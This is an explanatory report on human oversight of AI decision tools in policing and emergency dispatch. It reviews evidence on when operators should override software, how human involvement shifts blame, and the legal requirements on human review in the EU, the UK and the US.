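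Spangler and colleagues estimate that dispatchers would have been correct 72.2% of the time if they had always followed the software. That is about 26 more correct choices than they actually made in the 660 situations where they saw its recommendation. They overrode it in about 126 of those situations, so they were right in at most about 40% of the disagreements where only one side was right. Their overrides would have reduced errors only if that share had been more than half.

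The screen also showed whether the software was confident. The software's preferred patient was the sickest 78.5% of the time when confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low. Dispatchers could have relied more on their own view when confidence was low, but they followed the recommendation about equally often in both cases. Displaying uncertainty, which many designers recommend, did not help much here.

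Dispatchers removed some of the hardest cases before the software was involved. They left out situations where distance mattered, where a patient was outdoors and might freeze, or where healthcare staff were already with the patient. The 72.2% estimate therefore does not measure what would happen if software made every choice by itself.

The main result was also only just statistically significant. Some vital signs were missing, and the researchers acknowledge that filling the gaps with a different set of random numbers could make the result non-significant. Dispatchers may have repeated the randomisation to see a recommendation that had been hidden from them. Lee and colleagues judged this trial to have a high risk of bias and had some concerns about bias in the Copenhagen trial.

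The rest of their evidence is weaker. None of the 11 studies that developed new models tested them on independent data from elsewhere. The studies of language models used written scenarios or simulated calls. In one, GPT-4o Mini, an older OpenAI model, agreed with paramedics about which ambulance request should come first 76.5% of the time. This is promising, but it is little evidence of how the model would perform on real calls, which can have background noise such as a crying child.

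### Adding a person to a better tool

Researchers have also tested this outside emergency work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

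One research team's experiments, which used the same procedure for different tasks, suggest why. The figures are the share of correct answers:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The person made the final decision in both tasks. With the hotel reviews, people improved by 14 points when they had the AI's help, but they would have done better still by accepting all of its answers. With the birds, people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves. Across all the experiments, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

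The relevant comparison depends on what the agency is allowed to do. An English police force cannot let software make an arrest, so it needs to know whether officers do better with the software than without it. The average result for that comparison is encouraging. A force that could legally automate a task should also compare its staff with the software alone.

The experiments in that analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Only a small share of the comparisons included the AI alone.

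This time, AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are provisional. Results varied widely between experiments, so a police force's own tool may not perform like the average.

The new analysis found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task. In a control room, this could mean that software searches the records while the call handler listens to the caller, instead of both rating the same call. The finding is only a correlation across studies, and other differences between the studies might explain it. Improvements over people working alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis found no clear effect of explanations.

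### Screeners who noticed a faulty score

A mistake in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how staff respond when a tool goes wrong in real cases. Screeners on the county's child protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, they began receiving a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculated from government records. If the software estimated a high enough risk that a child would be taken into care, an investigation was "mandatory", although a screener could still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

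The county later found that the software had misread some of the records, often as zeros. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were badly wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made.

Screeners sent almost 60% of cases for investigation when the displayed score was from 11 to 15 but should have been higher, compared with about 30% of other cases with the same displayed scores. What social workers found when they visited the families also supported the screeners' choices. They offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, and in 15% of the other investigated cases.

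Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all cases marked "mandatory" and 57% of those wrongly given that label. So they resisted some false alarms, even though doing so meant asking a supervisor.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still look at the original records, had time to do so, and had learned the job before the software arrived. The researchers could not say whether people who had only ever worked with a score would do as well. The call handler in the invented example had six people waiting and no time to search the records again.

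The study shows that people can catch a tool's mistakes when they have another source of information. The researchers used the corrected score as their standard, so the study doesn't show that people predict harm better than a properly working tool.

### Judges who overrode a working score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 decisions by 62 bail judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm estimated whether each defendant would commit another crime or fail to appear in court, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases, including more than half of the cases where it recommended detention.

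Nobody can observe whether a detained person would have reoffended if the judge had released them. The researchers dealt with this in three steps:

1. They worked out whom the algorithm would have released if it had let out the same share of defendants as a particular judge.
2. They estimated how many of those people would have missed court or been arrested again. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so judges who released nearly everyone with low scores provided evidence about people whom stricter judges detained.
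3. They compared that estimate with what happened to the people the judge really released.

Using the same release rate for both prevents a judge from looking more accurate merely because she locks up more people.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their overrides increased the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by overriding at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

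The better judges were no more experienced than the rest, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, which the algorithm did not consider. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also became harsher with low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

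Letting only the best judges override the algorithm would require identifying them, and the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to do that reliably, even with hundreds of cases each. A police force that tried to rank its call handlers in this way would probably have the same problem.

These judges also had less information than most police officers do. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. An officer who can question a suspect has a better chance of learning something the tool has missed. But the law gave the judges a single aim that researchers could measure, whereas an officer deciding whether to make an arrest has several.

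More scrutiny did not make the judges more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Defendants' rate of misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier practice. They may have been protecting themselves from blame, as the College of Policing fears staff will do when they expect an inquiry. But an election is a crude way to hold someone to account for a decision, and a careful review of their reasons might work better.

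A recommendation can also affect decisions without giving anyone new information. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes research on bail in Kentucky, where adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. She suggests that a recommendation changes what a judge risks by making a decision, perhaps because following it gives the judge some protection if things go wrong. An agency testing a tool should therefore test the exact words staff will see, as well as the accuracy of the score.

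### When to trust experience

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began with opposite views of expertise, Kahneman having studied errors and noise, and Klein fire commanders who recognised what to do. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition requires a situation with regular cues to what will happen, and enough practice with prompt, clear feedback for the expert to learn those cues. An expert can feel just as confident when neither condition holds.

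The conditions give different results for different kinds of police and emergency work:

| Task | How regular are the cues? | How good is the feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Commanding at an ordinary house fire | Fairly regular | Often arrives within minutes |
| Ranking emergency calls | Mixed, and the caller may describe them badly | Often never reaches the call handler |
| Predicting reoffending | Weak | Slow, and missing for people in prison |
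| Judging the risk of a crush in a crowd | Partly regular, such as density and movement | Rarely clear, because disasters are rare |

An experienced fire commander's judgment is a good reason to override software at a house fire, but a much weaker one at a kind of fire she has never seen. The commanders at Grenfell Tower had plenty of experience, but not with combustible cladding. Software trained on ordinary fires might fail there too, so neither the commander's confidence nor the software's would be a reliable sign of a correct decision.

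Agencies that handle emergency calls can improve the feedback their staff get. An ambulance crew knows within minutes of arriving whether a patient's heart has stopped, and the service could tell the dispatcher the same day. A police force could tell a call handler what officers found at the address. This feedback would help staff learn which of their doubts to trust and give managers the data to check whether overrides were helping.

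There is least reason to trust intuition when predicting reoffending, and the results for the bail judges fit this. A statistical tool can at least apply weakly predictive cues consistently. That is a reason to distrust predictions made without one, but it doesn't settle whether the police should predict reoffending at all.

Crowds are a difficult case because disasters are rare. An officer may have supervised 200 football matches without a serious injury, but an officer with poor judgement and some luck would probably have the same record. Software that measures crowd density could warn him of crowding he can't see from the ground. But a model that predicts disasters, like the officer, has few past disasters to learn from. Reviewing near misses would give both more evidence to learn from.

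For fires and crowds, these are predictions, not test results. Klein's fire study recorded how commanders made decisions but did not compare the commanders with software. There is also little evidence on police tools, partly because British forces have kept few records of how investigators use facial recognition matches. Palmer, who works for a supplier, claims that AI could match police officers to tasks "much more quickly and accurately than a human", but he offers no measurements.

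A police control room could get better evidence by copying the Copenhagen trial. It could run its ranking software on every call, show the ranking to the call handler for a random half of them, and record what officers found when they arrived. It should also include emergencies that the software ranked low, which the Copenhagen researchers left out, because a call handler's doubt about the ranking could matter most there.

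## How human involvement shifts felt responsibility and blame

A control-room trial that counts how often call handlers are right to override the software would not record how a handler feels after a mistake or what other people think of him. Feelings and public blame are imperfect guides to moral responsibility, since people can feel guilty about a death they could not have prevented. But they still matter, because agencies often keep a person as the final decision-maker so that somebody will take responsibility, and a person who fears blame may decide differently.

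### Ten drone flights

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second flight videos. Thirty seconds into each one, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather or a broken camera. When the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

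A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or only one action. In the first nine flights, the AI left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that they had been responsible for the crash.

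People who could select only one action felt less responsible than people who could select two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. But they had decided faster and more accurately in the first nine flights. Felt responsibility and accuracy did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six actions.

The high accuracy with one action is unsurprising, because those participants could go wrong only by rejecting the correct action or running out of time. The more surprising result is that cutting six actions to two, which removed the worst ones, did not detectably help. With about 70 people per group, the study could detect a medium-sized difference but may have missed a small benefit.

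People with one action felt less responsible, but they did not clearly shift that responsibility to anyone else. They held the AI's developer no more responsible than the other groups did. Ratings of the AI's responsibility differed significantly only between the groups with one and six actions, and Faas and colleagues treat the AI's share as essentially unchanged. They did not ask about the responsibility of the organisation that deployed the drone, which in policing would be the police force.

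### Adding a second button

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as some meaningful choice remains. They warn that designers might be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices" instead, which they say should not count as effective oversight.

Their own results make this warning more serious than they suggest. They write that participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but the crash they asked about was unavoidable in every group. Participants with six actions were no more able to prevent it than those with one, but they didn't know that none of the actions would work. Participants' sense of responsibility therefore depended on the appearance of a choice.

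Suppose a dispatcher can only confirm the patrol that the software selects, and her managers then add a button for a second patrol that is always further away. If she is like the participants, she may now feel more responsible when help arrives late, although the second patrol could never have arrived sooner. To find out whether a choice is a token one, an agency should ask whether any available option could have prevented the harm, and whether the operator could have known which one.

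A button for refusing the recommendation does not necessarily give people a useful alternative. All participants, even those offered only one action, could reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues think this was because doing nothing could not save the drone. A call handler would be in a similar position if they could only accept a ranking or leave the call unranked.

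The participants were volunteers recruited online, with little or no experience of supervising drones, and nobody suffered when one crashed. An experienced dispatcher might feel responsible for a death even if she had only one button. But confirming 200 recommendations a shift for several years might weaken her sense of responsibility more than ten short videos could. The researchers waited until after the last crash to ask participants how responsible they felt, so the experiment cannot show whether people who feel more responsible check more carefully.

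### Supervising a car that kills someone

Observers may assign blame differently than the person involved does. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) had Americans read about cars that killed a pedestrian. In some cars, one driver steered while a second watched and could take over, and either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

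In one version, the car should have swerved but stayed on course. These are the average ratings from the second of three studies, which compared cars with and without a human supervisor:

| Who was driving | Person in the car | Car or its manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| The car, with a person supervising | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| The car alone, with a passenger | 32.6 | 75.6 |

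It is reasonable to blame a supervisor more than a passenger, because the supervisor's job was to step in. But observers blamed the car 16 points less when a person had failed to correct its mistake, even though the car made the same mistake in both of the last two rows. This is some experimental support for Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone.

The person's mistake seems to have affected blame more than her presence did. When a careful human was driving and the car wrongly took over and killed someone, participants in the first study gave the car a blame rating of 83.9 and the human 19.3. If the same pattern holds in policing, people would blame a faulty tool heavily when the officer had no chance to catch its error, and less when he had a chance and missed it.

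Awad and colleagues worry that juries would therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers to improve their cars. They point out that American carmakers largely escaped liability for crash injuries before the 1960s because people blamed drivers, and that it took regulation to make manufacturers design cars that protected occupants.

The participants were online workers who read short scenarios in 2017, before most people had any experience of automated cars. They might react differently to today's tools. Public blame may also be a poor way to detect an unfair tool. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that fairness, which affects how much people blame a human decision-maker, made no difference to their reactions to an AI system. It left open whether this would hold when a person and an AI work together.

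### Doctors who reject good advice

A doctor who uses software is more like a police operator in one respect, because she receives a recommendation and then acts. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited a representative sample of 2,000 American adults as potential jurors. They read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An approved AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision:

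| AI's advice | Doctor accepted it | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.77 | 3.87 |
| Unusual dose | 5.09 | 4.55 |

Doctors who rejected the AI's recommendation of the standard dose scored lowest, but they had departed from both the AI's advice and normal practice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two effects. Doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference was also 1.22 for the unusual dose. Giving the standard dose rather than the unusual one raised scores by only 0.68. Following the AI's advice therefore protected doctors more than following normal practice did.

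This protection may be shrinking. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans in 2023. This time, the software's agreement benefited the doctor by only 0.42 points. Participants still judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it, but their judgments did not differ significantly when the advice was unusual.

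Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts when deciding whether a doctor was negligent. They were more lenient overall, but they too rated rejecting standard advice as less reasonable than accepting it (5.31 versus 6.03). Professional reviewers may share the public's preference for following the tool, which matters for policing because officers often answer to other officers.

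A person's mistake can also look worse if AI had correctly warned them. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 participants tended to see a radiologist as more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had found it. An officer who dismissed a correct facial recognition alert, which would remain in the log, could face the same reaction if the man he let go then attacked someone.

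Evidence of care may soften this reaction. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later study, published in March 2026, in which mock jurors considered how a radiologist had used AI. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, the share who found against the radiologist fell to 53% when the radiologist had reviewed the scan twice. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, thinks radiologists still have too strong an incentive to agree with the software: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

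### Whether the police will blame the AI

None of these experiments asked people to judge a police officer or a call handler. The main evidence on public views of police accountability is CENTRIC's *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), an online survey of 10,114 people in the UK aged 14 and over. Their strongest concern was that the police would "pass the blame to AI if something goes wrong", which worried them more than errors or loss of privacy affecting them personally.

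CENTRIC asked whether people were concerned about this, not whether they expected it, and people can worry about things they don't expect to happen. While the survey was running, Sampson, who works at CENTRIC, suggested that a strong response might partly reflect attitudes to the police in general.

Respondents preferred to keep people involved. About 55% trusted the police to use AI to support their decisions, while 36% trusted AI to make its own decisions. Of the 32 uses CENTRIC described, the least accepted, at 27.4%, was software that would answer 999 calls and decide whether to send officers. But keeping a person involved did not remove concerns about accountability. Three-quarters wanted a mandatory accountability process before the police deploy AI, and fewer than one in five thought existing accountability was enough.

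Explanations reassured respondents less than the prospect of someone enforcing standards. About 30% said that explaining the AI and justifying its use would give them considerable or very high trust, while 40% said the same of effective accountability measures. This fits Bovens's view that an explanation counts as accountability only if consequences can follow.

Elish describes people who are blamed for a machine's mistakes, while the respondents from the public worried that a machine would be blamed for people's mistakes. A police force could shift blame either way without explaining why it bought the tool.

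Blaming the AI can damage trust even when nobody intends it. In *A New Year’s resolution for AI*, Sampson uses the example of West Midlands Police and the football match that never happened. Sampson thinks the force's particular risk was appearing to have tried to shift the blame to the software.

Following a tool can also protect officials from blame when they aren't trying to shift it. Awad and colleagues mention a murder in San Francisco that drew more attention to a bail algorithm than to the judge. They report a suspicion that judges may rely too heavily on risk scores for this reason.

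### The odds for a cautious operator

Suppose an operator wants only to avoid blame. She expects to receive an amount of blame B1 if she overrides the tool and turns out to be wrong, and B2 if she follows it and the tool turns out to be wrong. If p is the chance that an override would be right, her expected blame is:

override: (1 − p) × B1

follow: p × B2

She does better by overriding only when the first amount is smaller, which means that:

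p > B1 ÷ (B1 + B2)

Suppose the person making the final decision faces a penalty of 5 for wrongly overriding the tool and 1 for wrongly following it. She will override only when she is more than 5 in 6, or 83%, sure the tool is wrong. If she is 70% sure, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for overriding and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for following, so she follows advice that she thinks is probably wrong. In 100 such cases, she would make 70 mistakes instead of 30.

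The earlier rule for reducing harm has the same form, so the incentive becomes a problem only when blame is distributed differently from harm.

In the experiments, subtracting the doctors' reasonableness ratings from 7 gives a rough blame score. The score is good enough for an illustration but does not measure what a real jury would do.

| Person judged | Wrong override | Wrongly following | Confidence needed to override |
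|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor of an automated car, first study | 86.9 | 72.7 | 54% |
| Supervisor of an automated car, second study | 83.1 | 70.2 | 54% |
| Doctor advised to give the standard dose, US, 2020 | 3.13 | 1.23 | 72% |
| Doctor advised to give an unusual dose, US, 2020 | 2.45 | 1.91 | 56% |
| Doctor advised to give the standard dose, US, 2023 | 2.26 | 1.55 | 59% |
| Doctor advised to give the standard dose, judged by German doctors | 1.69 | 0.97 | 64% |

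The asymmetry appears in most of these experiments, but it is much smaller than five to one. The largest is about 2.5 to one, and part of that comes from the doctor departing from normal practice. In a third study by Awad and colleagues, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, the asymmetry was slightly reversed. The 83% figure therefore illustrates what a strong incentive would do, and these experiments do not show that operators face one that strong.

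A workplace could still create a strong incentive to follow the software, even if nobody there thinks overriding is worse. Suppose managers would assign the same blame, 4, for either mistake. They investigate every wrong override, because the software logs overrides, but notice only one in four cases where somebody wrongly followed it. The expected blame is then 4 for wrongly overriding and 1 for wrongly following, so an operator who wants to minimize blame needs to be 80% sure the software is wrong before she overrides it. Any extra typing required to override raises this threshold further.

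The incentive can also encourage too many overrides. A call handler concerned only with avoiding blame at an inquiry would raise the priority of almost every doubtful call, because a wasted patrol brings far less blame than a death. This would leave no patrols for the urgent calls. The call handler in the invented case accepted the low ranking, perhaps because the extra work of an override was certain and an inquiry seemed unlikely.

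Operators' expectations about blame matter more than what a jury would decide. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one doctor said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. Participants were also wary of the legal risks of departing from the AI's recommendations. A person who expects blame either way has less reason to defer to the tool than one who thinks it will protect her from blame.

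Blame seems to be only one influence on real decisions. It may explain how the bail judges behaved before elections, but dispatchers in Copenhagen regularly declined to act on alerts, even though ignoring a correct alert would have made a missed cardiac arrest look worse.

### Blame for the decision, whatever the result

The College of Policing's principle that reviewers should judge decisions by their quality could remove much of an operator's incentive to go against her own judgement to avoid blame. Suppose she has good grounds for being 70% sure that the tool is wrong, and both mistakes would do equal harm, so she should override it. A reviewer who judged only her reasoning would not blame her if she overrode the tool and turned out to be wrong, but would question her if she followed it, even if everything went well. She could then protect herself best by making the decision she thought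 was right.

Simply asking reviewers whether a decision was reasonable won't achieve this. When Tobia and colleagues asked participants essentially that question, they still judged doctors more harshly for rejecting the advice. The participants knew the patient had been harmed, and they had little information about why the doctor disagreed with the software. Some of the asymmetry may have been sensible, because if a tool is usually right, rejecting its advice without a reason is a worse decision than accepting it without one.

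Reviewers need to know the operator's reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, supports a recommendation that doctors record why they accepted or rejected an algorithm's advice, giving reasons beyond the fact that it came from the system. In a control room, reviewers could read such notes before learning what happened to the caller, so that the outcome would not influence them.

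Comparing operators with their peers could restore the asymmetry. Tobia and colleagues predict that the incentive to accept AI advice will grow as its use becomes more common, because what people consider reasonable depends partly on what is usual.

Credit for good overrides would help as well. If a correct override earns the operator an amount of credit C, the confidence she needs falls to:

B1 ÷ (B1 + B2 + C)

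Suppose a call handler expects 5 units of blame for wrongly overriding the software and 1 unit for wrongly following it. If she wants to minimize blame, she should override it only when she is more than 83% sure it is wrong. If she also expects 4 units of credit for a correct override, that threshold falls to 50%. A supervisor could give her that credit by telling her that a patrol she sent against the software's advice had arrived in time.

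## What the law requires of human decision-makers and who is liable

Courts and regulators decide separately whether a person was properly involved in a decision and whether anyone is owed compensation. A police force can involve a person properly and still have to pay for that person's mistake. It can also break the rules on automated decisions and owe no compensation because no one suffered a loss.

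The rules on human involvement mostly come from data protection law. The European Union's AI Act adds much more detailed requirements, but as of December 2026 its main duties for police and emergency tools do not yet apply.

### When a score counts as a decision

Under Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which covers police use of personal data, the police may not make a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affects them. A law can authorise such decisions, but it must give the person at least the right to have a human intervene. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as facial templates, need further safeguards.

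The word "solely" could make this rule easy to avoid. If any human approval were enough to exempt a decision from Article 11, a police force could have an officer click "accept" on every result. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) faced a similar problem with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers most organisations other than the police.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender turned a woman down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what it knew about her. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

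The CJEU divided the GDPR's rule into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect someone. It held that calculating a score could itself be a decision. The second condition was met because a computer did the calculation, and the third because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU therefore ruled that a score with "a determining role" in the outcome is an automated decision, even if someone at a bank then decides whether to lend.

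The judges wanted to close a gap that a narrower reading would have left. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have explained the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. An emergency caller could face the same problem if the call handler cannot explain a ranking and the supplier replies that it only sells software.

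The ruling might not fully apply to policing. The court was interpreting the GDPR, although Article 11 is worded similarly. SCHUFA and the bank were also separate organisations, whereas a police force that runs its own software and employs the call handler can be held accountable for both.

Much would depend on evidence of how people use the scores. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it was less clear that a SCHUFA score was a decision, and that the EU Court of Justice relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. Spanish officers' 95% agreement with VioGén seems close to "almost all", but a court would also need to ask whether the officers would have reached the same conclusions without the score.

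### What the AI Act will expect of the person

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it lists by purpose. One entry, quoted in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes systems that "evaluate and classify emergency calls" or set priorities for sending police, firefighters or medical aid. Other entries cover remote biometric identification and several police uses, such as assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime.

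The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities are expected to follow them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

| Tool | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Ranking emergency calls by urgency | Yes |
| Alerting a call handler to a life-threatening call in the queue | Yes, even though the call handler decides |
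| Transcribing emergency calls and picking out keywords | No |
| Scoring a victim's risk of domestic violence | Yes |
| Predicting where burglaries will happen, without naming anyone | No |
| Predicting a crush in a crowd | No, under the entry on victims of crime |
| Detecting speeding cars | No |

The examples come from the European Commission's *Essential Services* and *Law Enforcement* pages. In them, a tool's classification depends mostly on the decision it influences, and adding a human does not automatically take it off the high-risk list. The Commission leaves transcription tools off the list because they do not classify the call. This is questionable, since its own example involves panicked callers and poor sound, where a wrong word could do serious harm. In the invented case, one product both transcribed and ranked the call, so the whole product would be high-risk. If the force had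 bought a separate transcription tool, these duties would not have applied to the software that got the man's surname wrong.

Article 14 of the Act requires the supplier to design the system so that a person can oversee it effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The supplier must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which few laws mention by name.

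Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to give oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A police force would probably breach this duty if it gave call handlers an hour's training and no time to check anything, even if their screens had a working override button.

For facial recognition, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can exempt the police on the grounds that this requirement is disproportionate. A country could therefore exempt its police from a check that a stadium must carry out, even though the police can arrest people.

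The Act's introduction, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, weakens the check further. One of the two people can be the operator, and automatic entries in the system's log may be enough to record their verifications. The two checks may therefore not be independent, and the log would record two confirmations however briefly the people had looked.

For retrospective searches, Article 26 also bars the police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the match. They need authorisation from a court or similar authority within 48 hours when they search for a known suspect or a convicted person. They do not need it to initially identify a potential suspect from verifiable facts linked to the crime, such as by running a still of a burglar to find out who he is. The Act largely bans live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for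 abducted children.

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for these tools, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. The deadlines are later for systems already on the market, and those meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030, according to a timeline by the law firm Abreu Advogados. A control room that bought its ranking software this year may therefore have more than three years before Articles 14 and 26 apply to it.

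### Meaningful involvement in British law

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the rules on solely automated decisions that the UK had inherited from the EU. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The version for the police took effect in February 2026, and the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025) page has since confirmed that all the Act's data protection provisions are in force.

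Parliament did not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations saying that certain kinds of case do or do not meet the test. A future minister could declare that one click on a call ranking is enough. Without such regulations, a court would presumably consider whether the call handler had heard the call, understood the ranking and been free to change it.

A force can make an automated decision under the Act if it tells the person, lets them object and gives them access to a human who can reconsider. The rule is stricter for facial recognition because it uses biometric data, so solely automated decisions based on it need explicit consent or a basis in law, as Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* explains. The police can sometimes skip the usual safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, if a person reconsiders the decision as soon as "reasonably practicable". Kennedys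 advises organisations to watch how regulators and courts interpret that phrase. Even a prompt reconsideration would come too late to help an emergency caller facing an immediate attack.

Britain has no statute specifically on police facial recognition. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* that the force had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because its rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also not done enough to find out whether the software was biased. The force pointed out that an officer checked every match, but the judges did not accept this as a substitute for checking the software for bias, and noted that people also make mistakes when identifying faces.

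The government consulted on a new legal framework in the winter of 2025–26 and plans to legislate. William Webster, the biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, called this a "once-in-a-generation opportunity", according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* (May 2026). His Scottish counterpart, Brian Plastow, described the existing law as "patchwork".

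A police force can lower the match threshold for its facial recognition software without asking a judge, according to Biometric Update. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use 0.64, the value the National Physical Laboratory recommends, and South Wales lets officers lower it only with a full written rationale. Essex Police had used a threshold of 55, but with different software, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

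### Corroboration and AI-drafted reports in America

American states regulate facial recognition mainly by limiting what a match can prove. Washington State does not let police use a match as the sole basis for probable cause, the level of evidence they need for an arrest. Maryland has had a similar rule since October 2024 and requires additional evidence that the police obtained independently. Virginia does not let police use a match in a warrant application to establish probable cause at all, though a defendant can use one to show innocence.

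Detectives could easily satisfy a "sole basis" rule by adding a line-up identification that merely reflects the same resemblance. A rule requiring independent evidence is better, provided courts do not count such a line-up as independent.

A Florida bill would have barred police from holding a line-up after a facial recognition search unless they had some other basis for suspecting the person. The bill received no hearing in 2026, according to Right on Crime, a campaign group that supports limits of this kind.

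A Florida case shows why campaigners want a statute. Orlando's police already had a policy that a match was an investigative lead, not probable cause. Right on Crime reports that officers nonetheless ran a search using a decades-old mugshot of Beau Burgess and put him in a line-up, where a hotel employee picked him. He had a timecard showing he had been at work 70 miles away. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case. A statute would have given his lawyer a clearer ground for challenging the line-up, though it would not have guaranteed a better investigation.

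Before a Washington agency uses facial recognition to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, it must also ensure "meaningful human review" by trained people who have authority to change the decision. This rule, in place since 2021, is close to the AI Act's requirement for competence and authority.

Under California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, a police report written wholly or partly with AI must state that AI was used and name the program. The officer must sign the report to confirm that they have reviewed its contents and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the software and which video or audio the software relied on.

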